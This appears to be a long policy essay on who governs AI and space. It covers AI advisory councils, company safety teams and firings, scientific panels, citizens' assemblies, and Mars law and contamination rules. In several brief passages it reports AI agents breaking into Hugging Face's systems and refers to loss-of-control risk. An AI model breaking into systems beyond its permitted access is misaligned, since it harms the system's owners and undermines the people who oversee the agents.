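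On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Its members never had a chance to influence an AI product, and they had no fixed terms to protect them when their appointment embarrassed Google.

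#### Philosophers who write for AI models

Philosophers employed by AI companies can have much more direct influence. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a document that describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have and that it uses to train them. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author, and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote significant parts. A change to this document can affect how Claude answers millions of people, whereas OTA's analysts relied on members of Congress to read their reports.

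The writers' influence still depends on their employer. Anthropic can choose and rewrite the text without outside approval. Whether or not philosophers have special moral knowledge, this arrangement gives a few of them a great deal of influence over other people's conversations, and those people have no say in it.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's own safety staff see more than almost any outside adviser, but the company can fire them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

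OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what the researchers had disclosed.

Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. A letter from the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

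The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and a safety researcher can break those rules like anyone else. But OpenAI wrote the rules, decided that the researchers had broken them, and didn't explain how, so outsiders would have seen much the same events whichever account was true. The researchers also feared that their dismissal would discourage open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the offence was may share less than the rules allow.

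Whole teams are no more secure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control very capable AI, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders left. Two later safety teams also closed, the second in February 2026 after 16 months, according to the technology news site TNW. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the team assessing catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that senior researchers in each area now reported to its head of safety.

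#### How independent such roles can be

Even a formal power to stop a company may not work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats.

Medicine offers more protection than software development. Corrêa and colleagues point out that doctors train in ethics and can lose their licences for misconduct, while software developers need no licence and their professional associations can't stop them from working. A hospital manager who wants to run a dangerous trial therefore has to find doctors willing to risk their careers, and usually also needs approval from a research ethics committee.

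AI companies could copy some of this by giving safety staff fixed terms, letting an outside body review dismissals, or guaranteeing a right to take concerns to a regulator. Each protection would make a company more cautious about what it showed those staff, but a law could also require it to give them access to information. Without such protections, an in-house ethicist who reaches conclusions her employer dislikes can't count on keeping her job or on anyone outside the company hearing about them.

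### Scientific panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the report's content. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members for three years from February 2026. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, about four months after the panel first met, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel can describe the evidence but not prescribe policy. Its mandate excludes military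 uses, so it can't assess autonomous weapons.

Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* questions whether this will keep out industry influence, since four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Without them, the panel would know less about how companies build AI. It cannot demand documents to fill that gap, because its task is to assess existing research.

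The EU's scientific panel is the only one in the table with a legal route from a scientific warning to an investigation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission chooses independent experts to advise on general-purpose models. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which lets the Commission open an evaluation. They can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company. The Commission may decline to act in either case.

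Bengio leads both the Safety Report and the UN panel, and the UN's report cites the Safety Report, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, worries more broadly about relying on selected experts. He argued in September that if only 20 approved organisations may evaluate AI models, society will miss problems that members of the public could have reported (Simon (2026), in *Who’s in charge here?*).

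### How panels report disagreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its terms for likelihood numerical meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. But the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

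Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries line by line. This makes it hard for them to disown the findings later, but the cycle takes six or seven years. On that schedule, a report begun when GPT-4 came out in 2023 would appear around 2030. The UN's AI panel reports every year without government approval. It can also publish shorter briefs in between, but these undergo less scientific scrutiny.

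The AI panels mostly describe disagreement in words. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report said that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to need attention. It did not give the number of experts who held each view or the probability that "likely" stood for. The UN report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. An EU alert must give reasons, but the experts either send it or don't, so the Commission learns little about how divided they were.

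The UN panel's first brief, in September 2026, dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This position is careful enough that nearly every expert could accept it, so a minister who reads the brief can't tell whether the panel's members think the risk is 1% or 30%.

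#### What consensus leaves out

The IPCC has had this problem too. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists didn't understand it well enough to agree on a figure. The IPCC stated this omission, but a reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. That year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues warned that the search for agreement can hide the extreme possibilities policymakers most need to know about. In 2021 the IPCC said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

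Copying the IPCC's vocabulary wouldn't solve this for AI. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned camp put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the sceptical camp put it at 0.12%. Both numbers count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so the two camps could agree on that word even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

Defenders of consensus reply that reporting every extreme opinion gives cranks the same standing as careful researchers, and that governments act on clear messages. A panel could meet both objections by asking members privately for their probabilities and publishing the median, the middle half and the full range, with the main reasons for the highest and lowest answers. With 40 members, one eccentric would hardly move the median, and a minister could see whether the panel had one cluster of opinion or two. The probabilities would still be guesses,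 as are the judgements behind words like "may" and "could".

### Whether advice has changed a technology's course

The Warnock committee has the best claim to have changed the course of a technology. Its 14-day limit on growing embryos became law in Britain and a model for other countries, and laboratories that could have grown embryos for longer have stopped before then. But its greater effect may have been to let the research happen at all, since MPs had voted for a ban in 1985. The committee didn't do this alone. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, and the campaign by scientists and patients probably changed more votes than the committee's report, which was by then six years old.

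The evidence for OTA is thinner. Its studies fed into debates on energy, clean air and toxic waste, but The Scientist judged that its reports only occasionally had a clearly identifiable impact. Countries including Germany, Britain and the Netherlands copied OTA, which shows that their politicians valued such advice but not that it altered any technology. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped prepare the way for the 1992 UN climate treaty. Global emissions then kept rising for decades, although they might have risen faster without it.

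The AI panels are too new to judge fairly. In September 2026, Amodei cited developments at AI companies, not any panel's findings, as his reasons for a slower pace. The EU's panel may be the easiest to judge in a few years, because each alert has a date and a named model, and anyone can check what the Commission did next. To judge the others, researchers would need to find a decision that officials changed after reading the advice, and some reason to think that events alone wouldn't have changed it.

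## Citizens' assemblies and the case for public decision

Even when an expert panel gives good advice, somebody else has to decide what to do with it. Two separate arguments support leaving that decision to the public. One is that people have a right to a say in decisions that will bind them, especially when they can't opt out. The other is that large, varied groups judge well.

The argument from rights holds even if the public often chooses badly, just as adults may choose whom to marry even though many marriages fail. Experts' greater knowledge doesn't defeat it either because, as Estlund argued, knowing best doesn't give anyone authority over others. But the argument leaves open which public should decide. People in Kenya will live with AI that American and Chinese companies build, and they have no vote in either country.

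The argument that the public should decide because crowds judge well does not show that anyone has a right to take part in the decision. If crowds did predict well, a government could pay a group of people for their prediction and owe them nothing more.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the argument from judgement a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is about 84%. The table shows this chance for other cases.

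| Each person's chance of being right | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

Larger groups do better in the top row because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, while a slight tendency towards the truth adds up. They do worse in the bottom row because the slight tendency there is towards error.

Nobody knows which row applies to questions about the far future, and even experts can be in the bottom row. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, so a yes-or-no vote of that panel would almost certainly have been wrong, and adding more such experts wouldn't have helped.

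The votes aren't independent either, because people read the same news and share blind spots. Suppose that one time in five, a misleading report deceives most of the public and cuts everyone's chance of being right to 30%. The rest of the time, that chance is about 61%, which keeps the average at 55%. A majority of 101 people would then be right about 79% of the time, and a majority of a million people only 80%.

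Landemore and other defenders of group judgement rely on diversity to reduce shared mistakes. A nurse and a lorry driver are likely to overlook different things, which is a good reason to pick a group at random. But diversity can't supply knowledge that nobody has. The theorem also applies only if a right answer exists, and the question of whether people in 2200 should still have to work may not have one.

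### Why experts and the public disagree about AI

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through the author and speaker lists of 21 conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a wide gap between the two groups' views. The Forecasting Research Institute found a narrower gap when it put similar questions to its LEAP panel in April and May 2026.

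| Share who expect this | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Pew: AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| LEAP: AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 42% |
| LEAP: AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% |
| LEAP: AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% |

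The two surveys recruited people differently, so the rise from 17% to 42% doesn't show that the public has become more favorable to AI. Other polls suggest it hasn't. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

The gap may exist because the public doesn't know enough about AI. LEAP's public respondents did expect slower progress than its experts. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, against the experts' 2030. But knowing less doesn't always make people more pessimistic. In Pew's survey, only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

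Alternatively, the two groups may disagree because they have different things at stake. Someone who presents papers at AI conferences will probably gain from AI, and a cashier may well lose, so both could be right about their own prospects. Pew also found that 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country, a difference that knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain. But career interest can't fully explain optimism about AI, because superforecasters mostly work outside the field and 69.8% of them expected a good overall result, the highest share of any group in LEAP.

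I expect the gap between the public and experts to matter less for policy than it seems to. In Pew's survey, 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and majorities of both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much.

Giving ordinary people the facts would help show why they disagree with experts. If their views then moved towards the experts', ignorance was probably part of the cause. If they still disagreed, differing stakes or values would be the better explanation.

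### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* gives people the relevant facts before asking them for a decision. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they randomly select a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Members hear from and question specialists and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. The OECD had counted almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

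The second lottery can't correct for every difference between the volunteers and the population. If half the population is worried about AI, and 6% of the worried accept an invitation but only 4% of the rest do, 60% of the volunteers will be worried. Organisers can also match members to the population by opinion, as Britain's climate assembly did with concern about climate change.

Most people would never get a seat in an assembly, which is a problem for the argument from rights. In a worldwide assembly of 100, each person would have about a one in 80 million chance of selection. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* suggests letting the wider public follow the members as they learn, and passing the public's comments back to them. That may make the result easier to accept, but watching others deliberate gives people much less say than a vote would.

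### The French climate convention

France held the best-known large assembly after the "yellow vest" protests, which were fuelled by a planned rise in carbon tax (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". One of them, a 27-year-old who worked in the arts in Paris, told DW that she at first thought the text message inviting her was a joke.

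The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, which draws on observation of the debates, describes how closely the steering board worked with the members and how much technical and legal experts contributed. It also reports a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. The convention adopted 149 measures. A plan to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour got 60% of the vote, an unusually narrow result, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*.

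Macron had promised to send the proposals "unfiltered" to parliament or a referendum, and he committed to following 146 of them. DW reported that the government's climate bill contained fewer than half. The assembly's members then gave the government's response 3.4 out of ten for housing and 3.7 for transport. The government counted 75 proposals as implemented and 71 as under way, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams french government response*. Verfassungsblog reports that parliament passed a law in July 2021 that critics said had dropped or weakened many of the proposals, and that the government abandoned a planned referendum.

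A later independent count, LSE's *Policy impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (2025), found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations and described this as a larger effect than most people assume. The figure is far below the government's, and such counts depend heavily on whether a weakened version of a proposal counts as implemented. Governments may also pick the proposals they already liked, in which case even adopting a proposal in full doesn't show that the assembly changed anything.

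The convention shows that randomly chosen people can produce detailed policy with expert help, but also that an assembly can do little when a president breaks a promise to it. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the government put the question to a referendum in 2018, in which 66% of voters agreed. Because everyone had a vote, the result didn't rest on the authority of a small sample.

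### A world assembly to set the pace of AI

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would serve as the credible witness that rivals need before they trust one another to slow down, and it would let the public set the pace of AI development.

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a faster plan in case there isn't time for a full assembly. It has three tiers, each of which can correct the one before:

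1. Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, with regional differences left visible.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly that can ratify, change or replace the text.

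ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, so the companies could start quickly. But more than two billion people don't use the internet at all. AI models are also poorly suited to recording humanity's views. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Landemore responds that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That correction took more than a century in some countries, a worrying precedent for a draft meant to guide AI in the next few years.

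#### Who would convene it and brief the members

Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly. The UN already has some of the institutions needed. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that all 193 members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and that the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 alongside its scientific panel. But the UN belongs to its member governments, and Landemore and Tang want an assembly independent of them. The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that Patel and Wilson (2025) describe in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* might be a better host. It was being set up when they wrote, initially to work on climate.

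An assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery in proportion to world population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. American officials might object to these numbers, and they would have reason to ask whether members from China could speak freely.

Whoever briefs an assembly's members could largely decide the result. An assembly that heard only from people who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% would probably choose a slower pace than one that heard only from people who put it at 0.12%. The organisers could let each camp choose its own witnesses and publish everything the members read. They could also run two assemblies with different briefing teams. If both reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to attribute it to the choice of briefers.

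#### Why states would comply, and whether there is time

Landemore compares the finished constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties would frighten a country that has to import its chips, but hardly the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. President Trump has already rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

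The comparison also suggests a slow start. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, but the two treaties that turned its principles into binding law didn't take effect until 1976. The French convention took more than eight months in a single country. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, only the chatbot consultation could finish before then. That tier would also involve the least discussion and the most help from the companies whose pace is in question.

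A world assembly therefore seems unlikely to slow the present race on its own. It could still matter if the United States and China agreed to slow down for their own reasons and then wanted a limit that neither had written.

### What companies and the UN have tried

AI companies experimented with public input in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that runs "alignment assemblies", gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, says the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

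Meta did the most to get people to talk to one another. Its first forum, in 2022, brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants.

These experiments showed that companies could consult people on a large scale, but consultation hasn't become a regular part of how companies make decisions. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published the following January, with advice from outside experts and the model itself. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for such documents. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and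 the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the board's appointed members with one.

The "Democracy Levels" scale from Ovadya and colleagues sets milestones for organisations that want to make their decisions about AI more democratic, and lets outsiders evaluate their progress. The experiments of 2023 belong near the bottom of any such scale, since the companies chose the questions and remained free to ignore the answers. A company could move up by promising in advance to follow the result, even if it consulted no more people.

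Governments have begun to consult the public too. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels describes Engaged California, a state platform that uses AI to help residents deliberate about AI's effects on work. One of its designers, the former judge Tino Cuéllar, now runs global affairs at Anthropic.

#### The Citizens' Track

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A coalition of campaigners and researchers wants to add a *Citizens' Track* to the Dialogue. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) describes their model, a similar track for climate governance that began at the COP30 summit in 2025.

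The coalition would start with community assemblies around the world and link them to global talks. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organizers of those talks to create "docking points", where officials would have to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. Davies asks for less than Landemore and Tang do, because governments would still decide. The request is also easier to grant, and a docking point that required officials to answer in writing would already give citizens more than the French convention could count on.

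So far the track is mostly preparation. Its supporters held an event at the UN's Geneva headquarters the day after the Dialogue ended, and in September they were running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue listed "multistakeholder engagement" as a theme, but that phrase usually refers to organised groups such as companies and charities.

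### What an assembly can't do well

Members of the public are badly placed to work out why an AI agent broke into a computer system, because the work requires speed and specialist knowledge, and some details may be too dangerous to share widely. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would therefore leave diagnosis to specialists. Assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it will accept. They would also set limits on emergency powers in advance and later review whether officials had kept to them.

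The pace of AI is harder to divide in this way. Suppose an assembly decides to accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe. The concerned camp would say that AI development is far over that limit, and the sceptics would say that it is well under. The assembly could also decide what should happen when experts disagree, for instance by requiring a company to convince both camps before it proceeds. That question is about who should bear the risk of a mistake, so it suits an assembly much better than estimating the true probability does.

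#### Temporary groups and lasting ones

*AI and Democratic Publics* makes a more basic criticism of citizens' assemblies. It argues that people form their political views as members of groups such as unions, churches and parties, and accept compromises because they expect to deal with the same opponents again. An assembly is made up of strangers and disbands after a few months, and no organised group has to defend what it decided.

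One of the essay's examples is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to include patients and donors' families. After ten years, the participants reached a rough consensus that most could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, and 500 child-care centres. It helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

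The French experience supports this criticism, since the members could complain about the climate bill but couldn't threaten anyone with losing an election. But lasting groups have weaknesses too. Ten years is a long time in AI, and people who belong to no organisation may not be heard. The essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement ordinary politics. An assembly could work out a proposal that unions and parties then fight for, which is roughly what the Citizens' Track hopes community groups will do.

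#### People who don't exist yet

No lottery can select someone born in 2150, so members might vote for benefits now at the expense of people who will live then.

The philosopher Tyler John proposes a separate futures assembly of randomly selected citizens, who would later be rewarded according to how well they had served future generations. A member who sat in 2030 might get a larger pension in 2060 if the assembly's decisions had turned out well. This gives members a selfish reason to care about 2060, which ordinary politicians lack, but much less reason to care about 2200, when they will be dead. A later assembly could set the reward and be judged in turn by a still later one, so that each had a reason to look further ahead. But if the first assembly locked in its own values, later judges might approve because they had grown up with those values.

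A cheaper method is to ask some members to argue as if they were future people. In 2015 organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as though they were living in 2060, and those groups gave more priority to distant goals than groups without that instruction. However, they were imagining people much like themselves in the same town, and it would be far harder to imagine what someone would want after growing up among machines that did all the work.

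## Who decides about settling and using space

The residents of Yahaba who imagined living in 2060 could rely on later town councils to correct their mistakes, but settlers on Mars might not be able to have theirs corrected. Only a few governments and companies can send anything there, international rules are weak, and some early choices may be permanent. For example, if a ship carries Earth's bacteria into Martian groundwater, nobody will be able to remove them.

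Even close to Earth, whoever arrives first mostly gets to stay, as the political scientist Marianne Riddervold said in the Carnegie Council panel discussion *Why Space Matters and How to Govern It*. The number of satellites has grown from about 1,000 in 2010 to more than 10,000 now, and Riddervold said NASA expects 100,000 by 2030. The philosopher Ann Thresher told the same panel that people will probably continue in space the way they start, and distance is one reason to think she is right.

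### How distance weakens control

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, so a question and its answer can take up to about 44 minutes. A settlement that is losing air can't wait that long for instructions. But most lawmaking and court cases take much longer than that, so the delay alone wouldn't stop a government on Earth from ruling Mars.

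Travel is a bigger obstacle, because efficient flights to Mars are possible only about every 26 months and take six to nine months. A government might need almost three years to arrest someone there. But whoever sent the supply ships would have great power over the settlers until they could make their own medicine and spare parts. Earth's control would weaken most when the settlement became self-sufficient.

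The nearest star to the Sun is over four light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there. If the crew broke a rule on arrival, Earth would find out about four years later, and a second ship sent to stop them would arrive about 47 years after they broke it.

Lawmakers could change the rules after the ship had left, because radio signals travel faster than ships. If the ship travelled at a tenth of light speed, an update sent one year after launch would reach it about six weeks later. If it travelled at 99% of light speed, the same update would reach it only 100 years after launch. In either case, the crew could ignore the update. People on Earth can therefore reliably influence the crew only before departure, by choosing its members, the equipment and the settlement's first laws.

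Companies have already started writing such laws. In its 2020 terms of service, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, asked customers to accept that Mars is a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority.

### What the law allows

SpaceX's clause is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring countries have joined. Article II bars countries from claiming any part of space as their territory by declaring sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. Under Article VI, countries are responsible for what their companies do in space and must give them "authorization and continuing supervision". The United States would therefore remain responsible for a SpaceX settlement on Mars.

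This gives national officials a decision that affects everyone. An American company that wants to launch a ship to Mars needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, whose main job is to keep flying safe. A government may want its own company to get there first, which gives it less reason to supervise that company strictly. Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

#### Mining without owning the land

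Countries agree that nobody may claim the Moon as territory, but they disagree about whether a company may own the ice it digs up there. Supporters of mining say it may, just as a fishing crew owns its catch although nobody owns the high seas. The United States adopted this view in a 2015 law. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humanity and commits its members to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

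The American view has more support. Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that NASA helped launch in 2020, affirm that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Some countries may have signed mainly to take part in American missions. China and Russia have not signed, and Corey Trusty, a US Space Force colonel, told the Carnegie Council panel that their absence points to rival systems of space governance. Riddervold was more hopeful, because international rules often begin with a small group of states.

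The comparison with fishing gets weaker as mining grows, because a trawler leaves the sea in place, while a company that mined the whole of a small asteroid would have consumed something no country may claim. The Accords also provide for "safety zones", areas around a site where others should avoid interfering. The first company to dig in one of the few lunar craters with plenty of ice might use such a zone to keep rivals out without claiming to own the crater.

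#### Keeping Earth's microbes off Mars

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, writes the rules on *planetary protection*, which means preventing harmful contamination between worlds. The rules are not binding by themselves, but space agencies use them to meet their treaty duty to avoid such contamination. In the 1960s COSPAR set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a mission would expose another world to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. Later rules were more detailed and included limits on how many bacterial spores a lander could carry.

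NASA is moving away from the detailed rules. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces an order from the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, to return at once to the 1 in 10,000 limit and rely more on models of how microbes escape, travel and survive. Isaacman hopes to lower the limit later. Missions that search for life must still meet the existing requirements, and NASA's planetary protection officer has until December 2026 to recommend further changes. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that on 29 September a COSPAR panel endorsed a similar option that Mars missions could choose instead of the detailed rules. COSPAR's Bureau still had to approve it.

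The estimated risk of contamination depends on the probabilities assumed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lander crashes and releases microbes, a 1% chance that the wind then carries some to a wet place, and a 5% chance that they grow there. The combined risk is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. If the wind is three times as likely to carry them, the risk rises to 3 in 20,000, which is over the limit. In August NASA set up an outside team, M-FORCE, to re-examine such assumptions using more than 60 years of data, according to Blizovsky. He also cites a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection accounts for at most about 5% of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin Mars rover, so saving money is a fairly weak reason to relax the rules, though they may also cause delays.

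The limit applies to each mission, so the total risk grows with the number of flights. A hundred missions that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk would together have a 1% chance of contaminating Mars. Elon Musk wants a million people living there by 2050. At 100 passengers per ship, that would take 10,000 flights, with a combined risk of 63%. It would also be hard for any crewed ship to meet the limit, because every passenger carries trillions of bacteria.

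### The case for space ethicists

In *Why We Need Space Ethicists*, the philosopher Chelsea Haramia argues that scientists should study Mars before anyone settles it. Settlers' microbes may make it impossible to tell whether any life that scientists later find is Martian, whereas settlement can still follow the research. Haramia thinks that preventing a valuable project is worse than delaying one. She concludes that when a scientific project and another valuable project are compatible only if the science goes first, regulators should temporarily prohibit the other project.

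The argument depends on the science eventually being finished. Haramia also applies it to bright satellites, which leave streaks across telescope images, but astronomers will never finish studying the sky, so satellite companies could have to wait forever. Mars may be easier, because scientists could agree on a list of studies to complete first, though they would have an interest in making the list long. A working group has begun something like this, and *Preliminary Findings of the Mars Science Scope* (Cowing, 2026) reported its early results in November.

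Haramia doesn't think science should always take priority. She takes seriously the objections of Native Hawaiians, who have opposed telescopes on Maunakea, a sacred volcano, since the 1960s. She wants ethicists to help weigh such conflicts and new planetary institutions to enforce the resulting rules, since no single country can regulate everyone in space. Until those institutions exist, she suggests leaving enforcement to local governments. That could work for a telescope on Maunakea but not for activities on Mars, which has no local government.

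#### How the field formed

Space ethics grew out of space science, according to The Space Review's *“Space ethics” according to space ethicists*. In the 1980s, researchers studying whether people could make Mars habitable began to ask whether they should. Scientists and environmental ethicists collected their early answers in *Beyond Spaceship Earth* (1986). In 1996, some scientists briefly thought they had found traces of life in a Martian meteorite, which made Carl Sagan's question of whether alien microbes would deserve protection for their own sake more urgent. Scientists still did most of the work in the 2000s. More philosophers joined in the 2010s, as Musk and Jeff Bezos drew attention to commercial spaceflight.

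The article replied to two opinion pieces from 2020. Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for settling Mars, had accused a NASA working group on diversity of threatening to "abort space exploration". Joel Sercel and Steve Kwast had called for a new field of space ethics, which they expected to support property rights and rapid settlement. The ethicists answered that the field already existed and that its members disagreed about both. They described their work as finding fair compromises, testing arguments for and against a mission, asking how to carry it out well, bringing in neglected points of view, and continuing to ask these questions after launch.

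Northeastern University's *Space Ethics and Diplomacy*, which describes a project to build up space ethics, says that no such field exists to give guidance. This is partly true. Philosophers have published hundreds of papers on the subject, but no space agency or company has to consult them, and space ethicists admit they have far less influence than groups campaigning for settlement.

#### What ethicists could add

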